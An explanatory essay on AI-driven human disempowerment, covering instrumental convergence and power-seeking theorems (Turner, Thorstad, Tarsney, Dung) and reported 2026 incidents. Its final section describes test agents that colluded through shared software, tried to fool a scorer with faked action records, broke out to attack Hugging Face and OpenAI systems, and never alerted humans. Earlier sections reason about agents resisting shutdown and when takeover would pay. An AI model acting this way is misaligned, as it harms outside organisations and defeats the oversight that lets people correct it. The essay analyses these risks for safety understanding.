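# AI Agents With Their Own Goals, Human Disempowerment and the Automation of Work

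## What does it mean to say that people have been disempowered?

Human disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to bring about what they want. Writers on artificial intelligence use the term for two worries. The first is that AI systems acting on their own will pursue goals that the people around them do not share, and that those people will be unable to stop or redirect them. The second is that, even without conflicting goals, employers and governments may stop needing people if machines can do nearly all the work, and people may then lose the income and influence that came from being needed. The worries overlap because a system that can do a whole job without help can also pursue a goal without help.

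Some of the disagreement about whether people will be disempowered comes from different understandings of the word. One person thinks of a machine that nobody can switch off, while another thinks of a clerk without a job or a teenager who lets a chatbot decide what to text back. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even writers who discuss "loss of control" at length do not first establish what control is.

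### AI agents and detached goals

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. A chatbot that answers a question and stops is not an agent. An agent that keeps a workshop supplied with timber might read the stock list, compare suppliers, place an order and order elsewhere if the delivery is late, without a person approving each step. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) also counts handing tasks to other agents as something an agent can do. How much freedom an agent has is separate from how capable it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that a system can have broad permissions and perform poorly, while a very capable one can work under close supervision.

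Chin and colleagues use "goal" functionally, to mean a state of the world, or a set of such states, towards which something steers. In this sense, a corporation has the goal of raising shareholder value even though it feels nothing, and an AI system has a goal if its behaviour is directed enough towards some outcome. The definition applies whether or not the system has a conscious mind, and it does not imply hostility.

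Alignment is the degree to which a system produces what people want. AI researchers mostly apply the word to AI, but it applies equally to institutions, since a ministry or a market can serve the people who live under it well or badly. The wider use matters because an AI agent usually works for a firm or state, and the misalignment may be in that firm or state rather than in the agent.

A detached goal is one that an agent pursues and that neither comes from what the affected people want nor is corrected by it. Suppose a woman owns a firm that makes fitted kitchens and lets agents run its purchasing. The agents choose the suppliers, negotiate prices and place the orders. Their goal can be detached from what people want in at least three ways.

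She might state it badly. Suppose she tells the agents to cut monthly spending on materials, and they buy cheaper board that swells in damp kitchens. She spends less on materials, but her overall costs rise once customers complain.

She may also state the goal well, but the system has learned a different one. Developers train an agent on many examples and reinforce the behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals in line by line. If the cheapest reliable supplier in every training example was also the biggest, an agent that learned to buy from the biggest supplier would score as well as one that learned to buy from the cheapest reliable one. The difference appears only when the biggest supplier raises its prices and the agents keep ordering from it.

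In the remaining case, she wants profit and says so, and the agents have learned exactly that goal. They pay small suppliers ninety days late and buy lacquer from a plant whose neighbours cannot stand the fumes. The agents are well aligned from her point of view, but they pursue a detached goal from the point of view of the suppliers and neighbours.

Casper and colleagues define two engineering checks that help to sort these cases. Verification checks that a system meets its specification, the statement of what it should do. Validation checks that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of "the user, developer, or society". The agents that favour big suppliers fail verification if somebody tests them in a situation where the two goals differ. The agents that buy bad board pass verification but fail validation. The profit-seeking agents also pass verification, but the definition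 of validation leaves open whose needs count. They pass validation if only the owner's needs count, and fail if the neighbours' needs count too.

The profit case belongs beside the other two, even though firms pursued profit at other people's expense long before AI. Chin and colleagues also look beyond faulty machines, describing the AI industry itself as misaligned with society's goals where its ecological impact goes against sustainability policies. The second half of the definition stops the term from covering every business. Suppliers who can sue, customers who can leave and workers who can quit all correct a firm's pursuit of profit, if imperfectly, and the goal is detached to the extent that those corrections fail.

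### Whose power, over what, and compared with what

Policy documents tend to define the danger as a loss of human control over an AI system. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Disempowerment is a claim about people's own situation, and it can happen with or without that loss. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and note that people can lose this ability without any AI gaining it. A court overwhelmed by machine-made fake evidence can no longer do its job, though no AI system has taken charge of the court. People may also be unable to shut down a particular model and still run their lives much as before.

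Power in this sense is also different from comfort. Imagine someone whose every need a machine meets, and who could change nothing about the arrangement if she tried. Her life goes well and she has hardly any power. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds this into his account by requiring that a measure of power track the ability to make outcomes different, whatever the value of the outcomes a person happens to get. (Others have tried to put numbers on the idea, among them Heitzig and Potham, whose *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) starts from a person's capability to attain a wide range of possible goals.)

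The claim that people have been disempowered is incomplete without specifying which people. They might be the users of an AI system, bystanders who never used it, a class of workers, or humanity as a whole. One of these can gain power while another loses it. If a dozen owners of AI companies came to decide everything, humans would still be in charge of the world in one sense, but nearly every human would have lost power.

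Anyone who says that people have been disempowered also has to say what the power is over. As Chin and colleagues summarise it, Bales's *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* distinguishes domination, where AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, where they undermine people's power to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, where they play the key role in determining humanity's future. People could be rich, healthy and free from orders by AI systems, and still be disenfranchised.

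*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) defines disempowerment for a single person, who is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. In the paper's example, someone is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might persuade her that the forest is scrubland. It might nudge her into ranking economic needs above a forest she cares about, without misleading her about the facts. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her position, which she then sends.

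Whether the woman in that last case was disempowered depends on the definition. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that she could still have written her own comment, but they count what happens to a user, so a user can be disempowered while keeping all her capacities. If disempowerment means losing abilities, she has lost little. The disagreement is reversed for navigation. Sharma and colleagues hold that someone who loses the skill of steering by the stars but gains satellite navigation has not become less empowered, since she still gets where she means to go. Oberman describes a driver who asks an assistant for directions, finds it usually right, stops checking, and a year later cannot reconstruct the route alone. He counts this as a loss even though the driver's goals never changed.

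The main question is whether a person's power has to hold up against an adviser that might turn bad. Oberman thinks it does. He measures her power by what she could still guarantee whatever the adviser said, and he ties this to the republican idea in political philosophy that a person is unfree if somebody could interfere with her at will, even if nobody does. If a navigation system is certain to keep directing a driver where she wants to go, she has lost nothing she would miss. Such certainty is rare, so it seems right to count her exposure to bad directions as some loss of power, though a smaller one than being sent to the wrong town.

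Whether someone has been disempowered also depends on the baseline. Oberman compares a person with what she could have attained at the start with no AI adviser, but he concedes that unassisted skill fades with disuse, so this baseline assumes abilities she no longer has. Other baselines have problems too. An employee who did the kitchen firm's purchasing before it adopted agents has lost a job compared with last year. Compared with a world in which only her firm had refused agents, she may have lost nothing, because rivals with cheaper purchasing might have put it out of business. Compared with a world in which she had her own agents and sold purchasing services to a dozen small firms, she has lost a great deal. All three comparisons are legitimate, and people who use different ones will misunderstand each other.

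The difference between relative and absolute disempowerment also depends on the baseline. Suppose people command all of an economy that produces 100 units a year. Later it produces 900, of which people command 150 and AI-run organisations that answer to nobody command the rest. People have lost power in relative terms because their share has fallen to a sixth, even though they command 50% more than before. If they commanded only 60 units, they would have lost power in absolute terms too, and in the extreme case they could not meet their basic needs. The distinction disappears for things that do not grow with the economy, such as the say over where a road goes. If people's share of that say falls to a sixth, they have less say than before, however rich they are.

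Loss can also be sudden or gradual. In a sudden takeover, AI systems outmanoeuvre people after a jump in capability or in a coordinated betrayal. In *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) describe a slow version, in which AI replaces people in many small steps and they lose influence without any system having to seize it. Their argument rests on institutions no longer needing people. A gradual loss can still become absolute, and either kind may or may not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki call a loss permanent only when people have lost both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it.

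### Delegating a task and losing power over it

People often hand over decisions to accountants, pilots and spouses, and this usually helps them get what they want. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that meaningful agency does not require people to supervise every action, as long as they can challenge decisions and revise the arrangement. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not treat deference as a harm in itself. So handing a task to an AI agent is not enough to count as disempowerment. A workable test is whether the person can check the result and take the task back. If she can't, she has lost power rather than delegated, whatever her contract says.

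At first, the owner of the kitchen firm passes easily. Every Friday she reads a short log that gives the reason for each order, and she can cancel any order before the goods ship. Two of her staff still know how to buy board and hinges, and a competing software company could take over the purchasing within a week. She has more power than before, because the purchasing gets done and her days are free.

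She would understand less if the log were forty thousand lines long and the explanations rested on price forecasts that she could not judge. She would still see whether materials arrived and what they cost, and she could dismiss the agents on those grounds, as she might dismiss an accountant whose methods she never followed. But she could no longer catch a problem that does not show in the totals, such as a better deal that the agents passed over. If their goal had become detached, her other powers would be less useful, because she would not know when to use them.

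Suppose instead that she understands everything the agents do but can't reverse any of it. They sign three-year contracts as soon as they find a good price, and she reads a clear explanation of each one on Friday. She can stop them from signing new contracts, but she can only watch the existing ones run until they expire.

In the hardest variation, the agents are difficult to replace. She understands the orders and can cancel any of them, but the two experienced buyers have left, the suppliers' systems now deal only with other agents, and the software company holds the record of which suppliers deliver on time. She still has the right to switch the agents off, but doing so would stop production for months. The software company can therefore raise its fee by nearly the cost of that stoppage, and she will pay. Her position resembles that of the user in Oberman's argument, who is always "free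 to ignore" an adviser in a single exchange but grows reliant on it over the whole relationship. Nobody took anything from her on any particular day. If she could hire and train new buyers in half a year, the loss would be real but recoverable, and by the test her disempowerment would be a matter of degree.

People can depend on experts without being disempowered, as long as institutions can check and replace those experts on their behalf. Patients cannot check a surgeon's work or undo the operation, but licensing boards, rival surgeons and courts can understand what the surgeon did and can remove him. The test therefore does not imply that surgery disempowers patients. For most complicated things, the ability to check and replace has to belong to an institution. Dependence on AI agents would pass the same test only if the institutions that check the agents could still do so without relying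 on those agents.

### The same agent, for its owner and for an employee

Economists and AI researchers care about a kind of delegation called autonomous labour, which is paid or productive work that AI agents do from start to finish, even if a person supervises them. A buyer who has an AI system draft her emails but negotiates with the supplier herself is still doing the work. At the kitchen firm the agents do the work, and the owner's Friday reading is supervision.

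In the first version of the firm, the owner passes the test on every count, but an experienced buyer whose job has gone has lost the power she had there. The owner needed her knowledge of the suppliers, so she could ask for a raise, and when she refused to deal with a factory that had a bad safety record, the owner usually gave way. She had this power because losing her would have harmed the firm. Once the agents can do the purchasing, losing her would do almost no harm, so she loses her influence, possibly well before anyone dismisses her.

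The test for delegation does not protect the buyer, because she delegated nothing. The owner gave her task to the agents, and only the owner can take it back. Better alignment in the narrow sense would not help her either. The agents may do exactly what the owner wants, with no mistake in their instructions or training, and still leave her worse off.

The buyer need not lose overall. If she can afford agents of her own, she might set up a purchasing service and end up with more power than she had as an employee. What happens to her depends on who owns the agents, what else she could do for a living, and whether anyone else still needs something she can provide. The owner is secure only as long as somebody needs an owner to run the firm. If agents can one day run a whole kitchen business, the bank that finances hers can make the same calculation about her that she made about the buyer.

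## Would agents with goals of their own seek power over people?

A detached goal matters most when people can no longer correct it. The purchasing agents that favoured big suppliers were a nuisance while the owner of the kitchen firm could cancel their orders. They would be a far worse problem if their goal gave them a reason to stop her from cancelling. Some AI researchers think almost any goal would give a capable agent such a reason, because an agent that is stopped usually can't achieve its goal.

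Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same means useful. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012 made the best-known cases for the claim. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reviews the means they proposed. Staying in operation is the most obvious, since a destroyed machine cannot pursue its goal. Another is keeping the final goal unchanged. If an agent set on making as many paperclips as possible lets someone change its goal to making as few as possible, there will probably be fewer paperclips. The list also includes gaining resources and information, reasoning better and keeping options open. Most of these are forms of power, in the sense of an ability to influence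 what happens.

An agent could seek power for these reasons without being hostile to people. Bostrom claims that certain things would raise an agent's chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and he infers that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Most of the dispute is about that inference.

### Carlsmith's argument

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) turns the idea into an argument for catastrophe. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out its six premises, which concern the period up to 2070:

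1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic enough to matter.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Building aligned systems of this kind will be much harder than building misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has been disempowered.
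6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe, meaning roughly one that permanently ruins humanity's prospects.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) restates "powerful enough" as outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military or political strategy, engineering and persuasion. Carlsmith relies less than earlier writers on a sudden jump in AI capabilities or a single actor coming to dominate the world, and he tries to avoid modelling agents as maximisers of a mathematical utility function.

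Carlsmith assesses each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so readers can multiply their own probabilities for the premises to get the probability of the conclusion. If a reader gives every premise 80%, the conclusion has a probability of about 26%, and if she gives each 95%, it has about 74%. She could therefore find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely, though few people would ignore a 26% chance of permanent disaster.

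Instrumental convergence supports the premises that misaligned systems would seek power, because power helps with many goals, and that alignment would be hard, partly because it is difficult to find useful goals for which power would not help. Thorstad attacks the argument's reliance on instrumental convergence. He notes in passing that the sixth premise can also be challenged, since several of the forms of disempowerment that Bales distinguishes could fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

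### What Turner and colleagues proved

Sceptics have long suspected that the idea of power-hungry machines projects human ambition onto software. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how much of the idea holds without assuming that machines have human psychology.

They use Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The model has a finite number of states, and in each state the agent takes an action that moves it to another state, sometimes with chance affecting which one. A reward function assigns each state a number, which is the agent's reward there. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1,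 determines how much the agent values later rewards. At 0.5, a reward loses half its value with each step of waiting, and near 1 it loses almost none.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, with each reward function standing for one possible goal. If V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent in state s can collect under the reward function R, then its power, averaged over a distribution D of reward functions, is

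$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right]$$

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer influence. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. An agent that can stay forever in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

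Now imagine an agent at a fork. The left path leads to a single end state, A, where the agent stays for ever. The right path leads to a hub, from which it can go on to B, C or D and stay there. Assume the agent is so patient that only the end state matters to it. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, ties practically never happen and each end state is equally likely to be the best. The best end state therefore lies behind the hub with probability 3/4, and the agent goes right in three cases out of four. It does this because it is more likely to find what it is after there, and it need not value having options at all. (With uniform rewards the hub's power is also 3/4, but that number is the average reward from the best of three states and not the probability of going right.)

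The example requires a patient agent. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state, and it goes left half the time because the hub is as likely as A to have the higher reward.

The theorem does not require random rewards. Any four different numbers, say 10, 6, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. In 6 of these assignments A gets the 10 and the agent goes left, and in the other 18 it goes right. Turner and colleagues call the full set of assignments an orbit. In their proof, swapping the rewards of A and B turns every assignment that favours left into one that favours right. The same swap turns only some of the right-favouring assignments into left-favouring ones, because often the best state is C or D, whose rewards do not change. So at least as many assignments favour right as left, whatever the four numbers are.

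The paper defines "most" by this kind of count. Most reward functions favour right over left if, in every orbit, at least as many reassignments strictly favour right as strictly favour left. The general guarantee is therefore only that at least half of the reassignments favour right, leaving ties aside, and the 3/4 comes from the shape of this fork. The count also gives each reassignment the same weight, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some may be more likely than others in practice.

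The general result applies to any environment in which the options that one action leaves open include a copy of all those that another leaves open. The most important application is shutdown, which modellers usually represent as a state that the agent can never leave, like A, while staying in operation leads to many other states. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to one "game over" state and staying alive leads to thousands of possible futures, so most reward functions make it optimal for a patient player to stay alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score. Turner and colleagues conclude that patient optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

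Optimal agents do not always choose the more powerful position, so the result is not a tautology, even though power is useful by definition. The paper describes an environment in which one action leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of 2/3. The action that leads to less power is optimal with probability 2/3, because the more powerful position is a detour for most goals.

The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It covers optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can observe completely, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that trained systems are rarely optimal. An optimal agent can use every option that exists, including ones a real agent would never discover. Turner and colleagues remark that some policy would have a reader pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say she has the power to win the lottery. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend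 To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up by Turner and Tadepalli, drops the assumption of optimality. It requires only that the decision-making procedure be retargetable, which roughly means that someone could aim it at other outcomes by changing its settings. Many procedures that are far from optimal have this property.

The theorem also treats the reward function as the agent's goal, an assumption that is harder to remove. In practice, developers use reward to adjust a system during training, and the system can end up pursuing something else, like the agents that learned to buy from the biggest supplier. We cannot learn which goals training produces from a theorem about all possible reward functions. The theorem does not cover effects on people either. Turner and colleagues conjecture that patient optimal agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but write that they do not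 yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers anyone else.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than anyone has supported, though he does not contest the proofs. He separates three claims that are often given the same name.

Goal Realization is the claim that some things, such as power, would raise an agent's chance of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the stronger claim that these agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

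Goal Pursuit does not follow from Goal Realization, because agents have more than one goal. Thorstad says that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is an even larger step. Most people pursue some money, few would harm others badly to get it, and hardly anyone wants total and permanent control over humanity. To predict that AI agents would want such control, one has to show that they would find it acceptable to disempower everyone for the sake of their goals.

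The usual informal argument for power-seeking is that people will deploy misaligned agents, and that misaligned agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad replies that misalignment varies in severity. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the agents assign far too little weight to human disempowerment, or value some other goal so highly that enough of it would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity.

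Thorstad gives examples of goals that were badly stated or wrongly learned, like those at the kitchen firm. An agent rewarded for having few visibly dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. People may not notice the bad goal, particularly if the agent benefits from hiding it. Thorstad accepts that some of this will happen and go undetected, but he doubts that it will lead to catastrophe. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, he argues, and language models understand instructions and morality far better. He told the language model GPT-4o that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

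This is good evidence against one old picture of the danger, in which a machine takes a badly worded order literally because it doesn't understand what people mean. It is weaker evidence about learned goals. A chatbot that explains why it would be wrong to give people tumours can recognise the right answer, but an agent may recognise what people want and still act on something else. The profit-seeking agents at the kitchen firm, for example, could explain why small suppliers dislike waiting ninety days for their money. Agents' behaviour in tests and deployment is more direct evidence about their goals than a chatbot's answer to a question.

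Thorstad has three further objections to the theorem. First, even if most agents would resist shutdown, this only helps explain why people could not easily stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them. It gives no reason to think that agents would try. Second, seeking power in the theorem's sense can be harmless, since an agent could put itself in the best position to achieve its goals when those goals are to help humanity or save the whales. Third, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might close off an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

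This objection is effective against the argument for catastrophe, but it still allows for a good deal of disempowerment in the wider sense. If an agent only resists shutdown, the people who rely on it have already lost the ability to take a task back.

Thorstad's next objection uses a thought experiment called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, each standing for something harmless, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do by staying active. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favour going to Dreamland, so the danger seems absurdly easy to remove. Someone could answer that a clever agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad is sympathetic to that answer, but if it is right,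 counting states was a poor guide to begin with.

If we split the end state A in the fork into five rooms and draw a separate reward for each, there are eight end states, three of them behind the hub, and the chance that the agent goes right falls from 3/4 to 3/8. If the five rooms are really one place under five names, they should share one reward and the chance should stay at 3/4. So the result depends on how the modeller divides up the world and on whether the agent's goals match those divisions, and the theorem does not determine either.

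I think the last objection is the most serious. The theorem concerns what would be optimal if someone shuffled the agent's values, but an agent acts on the values it has. A person might value helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would make the person a robber, but that does not mean the person could easily have been one. If blackmail and murder were also options, more permutations of the person's values would lead to crime, but the person would be no more likely to commit one. Similarly, if training reliably produces agents that accept shutdown, it hardly matters that most permutations of their values would make them resist it.

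Turner and colleagues partly concede this. They write that an arbitrary reward function should be expected to favour power-seeking only "in the absence of prior information", and that designers usually try to specify a good one. The risk therefore depends on how closely training produces the intended goal, and on what happens when it fails. Suppose developers want the agent at the fork to prefer A and succeed 90% of the time, while the other 10% of agents get random rewards. Then 7.5% of the agents go right, compared with 75% if all of them had random rewards. That is a large improvement, but about 75 of every thousand agents deployed would still go the wrong way. The calculation also assumes that failures are random, and nobody knows whether they are. Training that rewards getting things done might produce failures that favour power-seeking.

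### When power-seeking is predictable

Tarsney wrote his paper partly in answer to a 2024 version of Thorstad's, and Thorstad's 2026 version does not cite Tarsney's paper. Tarsney agrees that the existing theorems depend on too many details of reinforcement learning, but he thinks the old idea contains some truth, which he tries to prove with fewer assumptions about goals.

In Tarsney's model, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility, meaning it gives each outcome a value and picks the lottery with the highest average value. To represent ignorance of the agent's goals, Tarsney draws those values at random without favouring any outcome, and assumes only that the agent is not indifferent between all of them.

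One position gives more power than another, in his simplest sense, if it offers all the same lotteries and some additional ones. No set of values makes the smaller position better, and some make the larger one better, so an agent with randomly chosen values is more likely than not to choose the larger. Survival usually fits this pattern. A surviving agent could do nothing, with roughly the same result as if it had been destroyed, or it could do something else. Free information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. This reasoning compares what the agent could bring about in the outside world and does not count states, so describing one shutdown state as a thousand separate states would not affect it.

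Tarsney also considers a more powerful position, in which the agent can take any lottery it had before and shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. More money or computing power might come close to this. A random agent would choose the more powerful position with probability 1 and accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get there.

Most real choices close off some possibilities and open others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices and still predict what a random agent will do. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, for example, one option might let the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. Another might let it raise any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster gets an expected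 utility of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the second. An agent that cares about only one outcome gets 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which option gives the agent more power therefore depends on its goals, which are unknown.

The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a real chance at absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. In his model, no position is better for any goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent would still pass it up if trying meant giving up too much or if it expected to do well without it. Suppose an agent's goal is scored from 0 to 1, with a successful takeover bringing 1 and a failed one 0. An agent that can expect 0.99 by cooperating with people should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99%. For an agent that can expect only 0.05, a 6% chance is enough. If many AI agents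 and human institutions limit each other's power, as powerful people do today, few agents will have a good chance of taking over without giving up much, and instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what they will do.

Tarsney leaves two possibilities open. An agent might be averse to seeking power as such, whatever it would gain. And one agent can gain power without another losing it. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each could get any topping by asking, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. They come into conflict when they want different toppings and stop deferring.

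### Dung's argument and the case for compromise

The philosopher Leonard Dung goes further than Carlsmith and argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His premises are that people will be able to build AI capable of doing this, that they will build it, that some of it will be misaligned, that the misaligned AI will try to disempower humanity, and that it will succeed. Dung counts an AI as capable only if it would succeed when it tried. This makes the last premise almost automatic but the first harder to establish, because a decent chance of success is not enough.

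Dung uses instrumental convergence to support the fourth premise, that misaligned AI would try to disempower people, so Thorstad's objection applies to it in full. In an online discussion of the paper, *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a critic objects that the reasoning "proves too much". People and states with conflicting aims also find power useful, yet they mostly trade and negotiate, because war is expensive and a bargain usually leaves both sides better off. Dung replies that he means a single coordinated agent that is powerful enough and completely indifferent to people's freedom and welfare. If the agent lacks either the coordination or the indifference, he finds the outcome hard to predict.

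*AI Survival Stories* gives a reason the comparison with states might fail. States keep the peace partly through deterrence, which requires that each side can hurt the other, and people may have no way to hurt an AI vastly more powerful than they are. A bargain also has to give the stronger party more than it could take by force. So the case for compromise is convincing while people can still make threats or offer something the AI wants, and it weakens as they lose the ability to do either.

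### Which agents the argument covers

Instrumental convergence alone does not justify predicting that AI agents in general will try to take over. The argument for the full catastrophe applies to an agent that plans far ahead and chooses its actions for their results. Its goal must leave it far from satisfied under any arrangement that people would accept, and it must give little weight to whether people stay in control. It must also have a good chance of gaining overwhelming power, alone or with others that share its goal, without too great a sacrifice. If such an agent existed, Tarsney's analysis gives good reason to expect it to seek power over people. None of these proofs can establish whether training would produce one.

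It would take much less for one owner to lose control of part of her business than for humanity to be disempowered. Suppose one of the kitchen firm's agents has to buy forty sheets of board by Friday and then stop. It will almost certainly succeed without extra power, so it has almost no reason to resist the owner. An agent with the open-ended goal of keeping material costs down for years has more reason to resist. It has no prospect of ruling the world, but it would achieve more of its goal if she could not replace it, and it could make itself harder to replace by signing long contracts or keeping the supplier records to itself. This is ordinary Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad's doubts about it depend on the agent having other values that hold it back, such as respect for the owner's right to change her mind. If those values were missing or too weak, she could lose control of her purchasing.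 She could also lose influence to agents that never seek power, if the people around her stopped needing her.

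## What have AI agents done when their goals came apart from what people wanted?

The arguments about power-seeking concern agents that might exist. Most evidence about agents that developers have trained comes from tests, and in July 2026 two of those tests went beyond their test environments and reached the real internet.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, used a set of 898 exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. In each exercise, an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The instructions prohibited getting the flag any other way. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and each was supposed to work alone without internet access.

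Many of the exercises turned out to be impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave each other messages in a piece of shared software. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Two of the researchers work at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and the third works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI gave them six days on its premises and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. Over five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

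Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the flags without doing the exercises. They could have handed these in and passed, because OpenAI's version of the test didn't check how they got them. But some had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they concluded that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had skipped the exercise. So they tried to fool the scorer. They worked on swapping the target programs for easier ones, faking the records of their own actions, and finding out how the scoring worked. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about the scoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents did all this "for no improvement on evaluation score".

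Wijk and colleagues looked at the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 hoped to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. About 60% seemed to care most about the scorer and 30% about solutions or records. An AI system classified the reasons and the investigators had no time to check its work carefully, so the exact figures deserve little weight. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking up answers. The difference matters for prevention because a company can hide answers better, but agents that study how they are scored can also study any new scoring system.

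The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took a limited amount of private data and obtained credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data.

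Nobody stopped the attack at its height. Most of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July. They could have noticed much earlier, because an internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several failures. OpenAI could have ended the runs at any time, but the people in charge of the response did not know how much there was to stop.

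Many of the agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it considered this manipulation. But of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Thorstad took comfort from a chatbot that gave good moral reasons for refusing a monstrous order, but these agents often recognised the problem too and rarely changed what they did.

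The investigators found little sign that agents wanted to deceive people. About 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, but those were small experiments aimed at the automated scorer. In the clearest attempts to mislead humans, agents attached harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious code. This finding is less certain than the basic facts of the attack, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of the material. About 5% of the attacking agents ran on that same model, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

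### The British cyber tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a smaller incident in the same month. It asked agents to solve a security challenge on a simulated network, for example by finding a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

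Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these 19 actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These rates are rough because most of the actions were part of one agent's single long effort.

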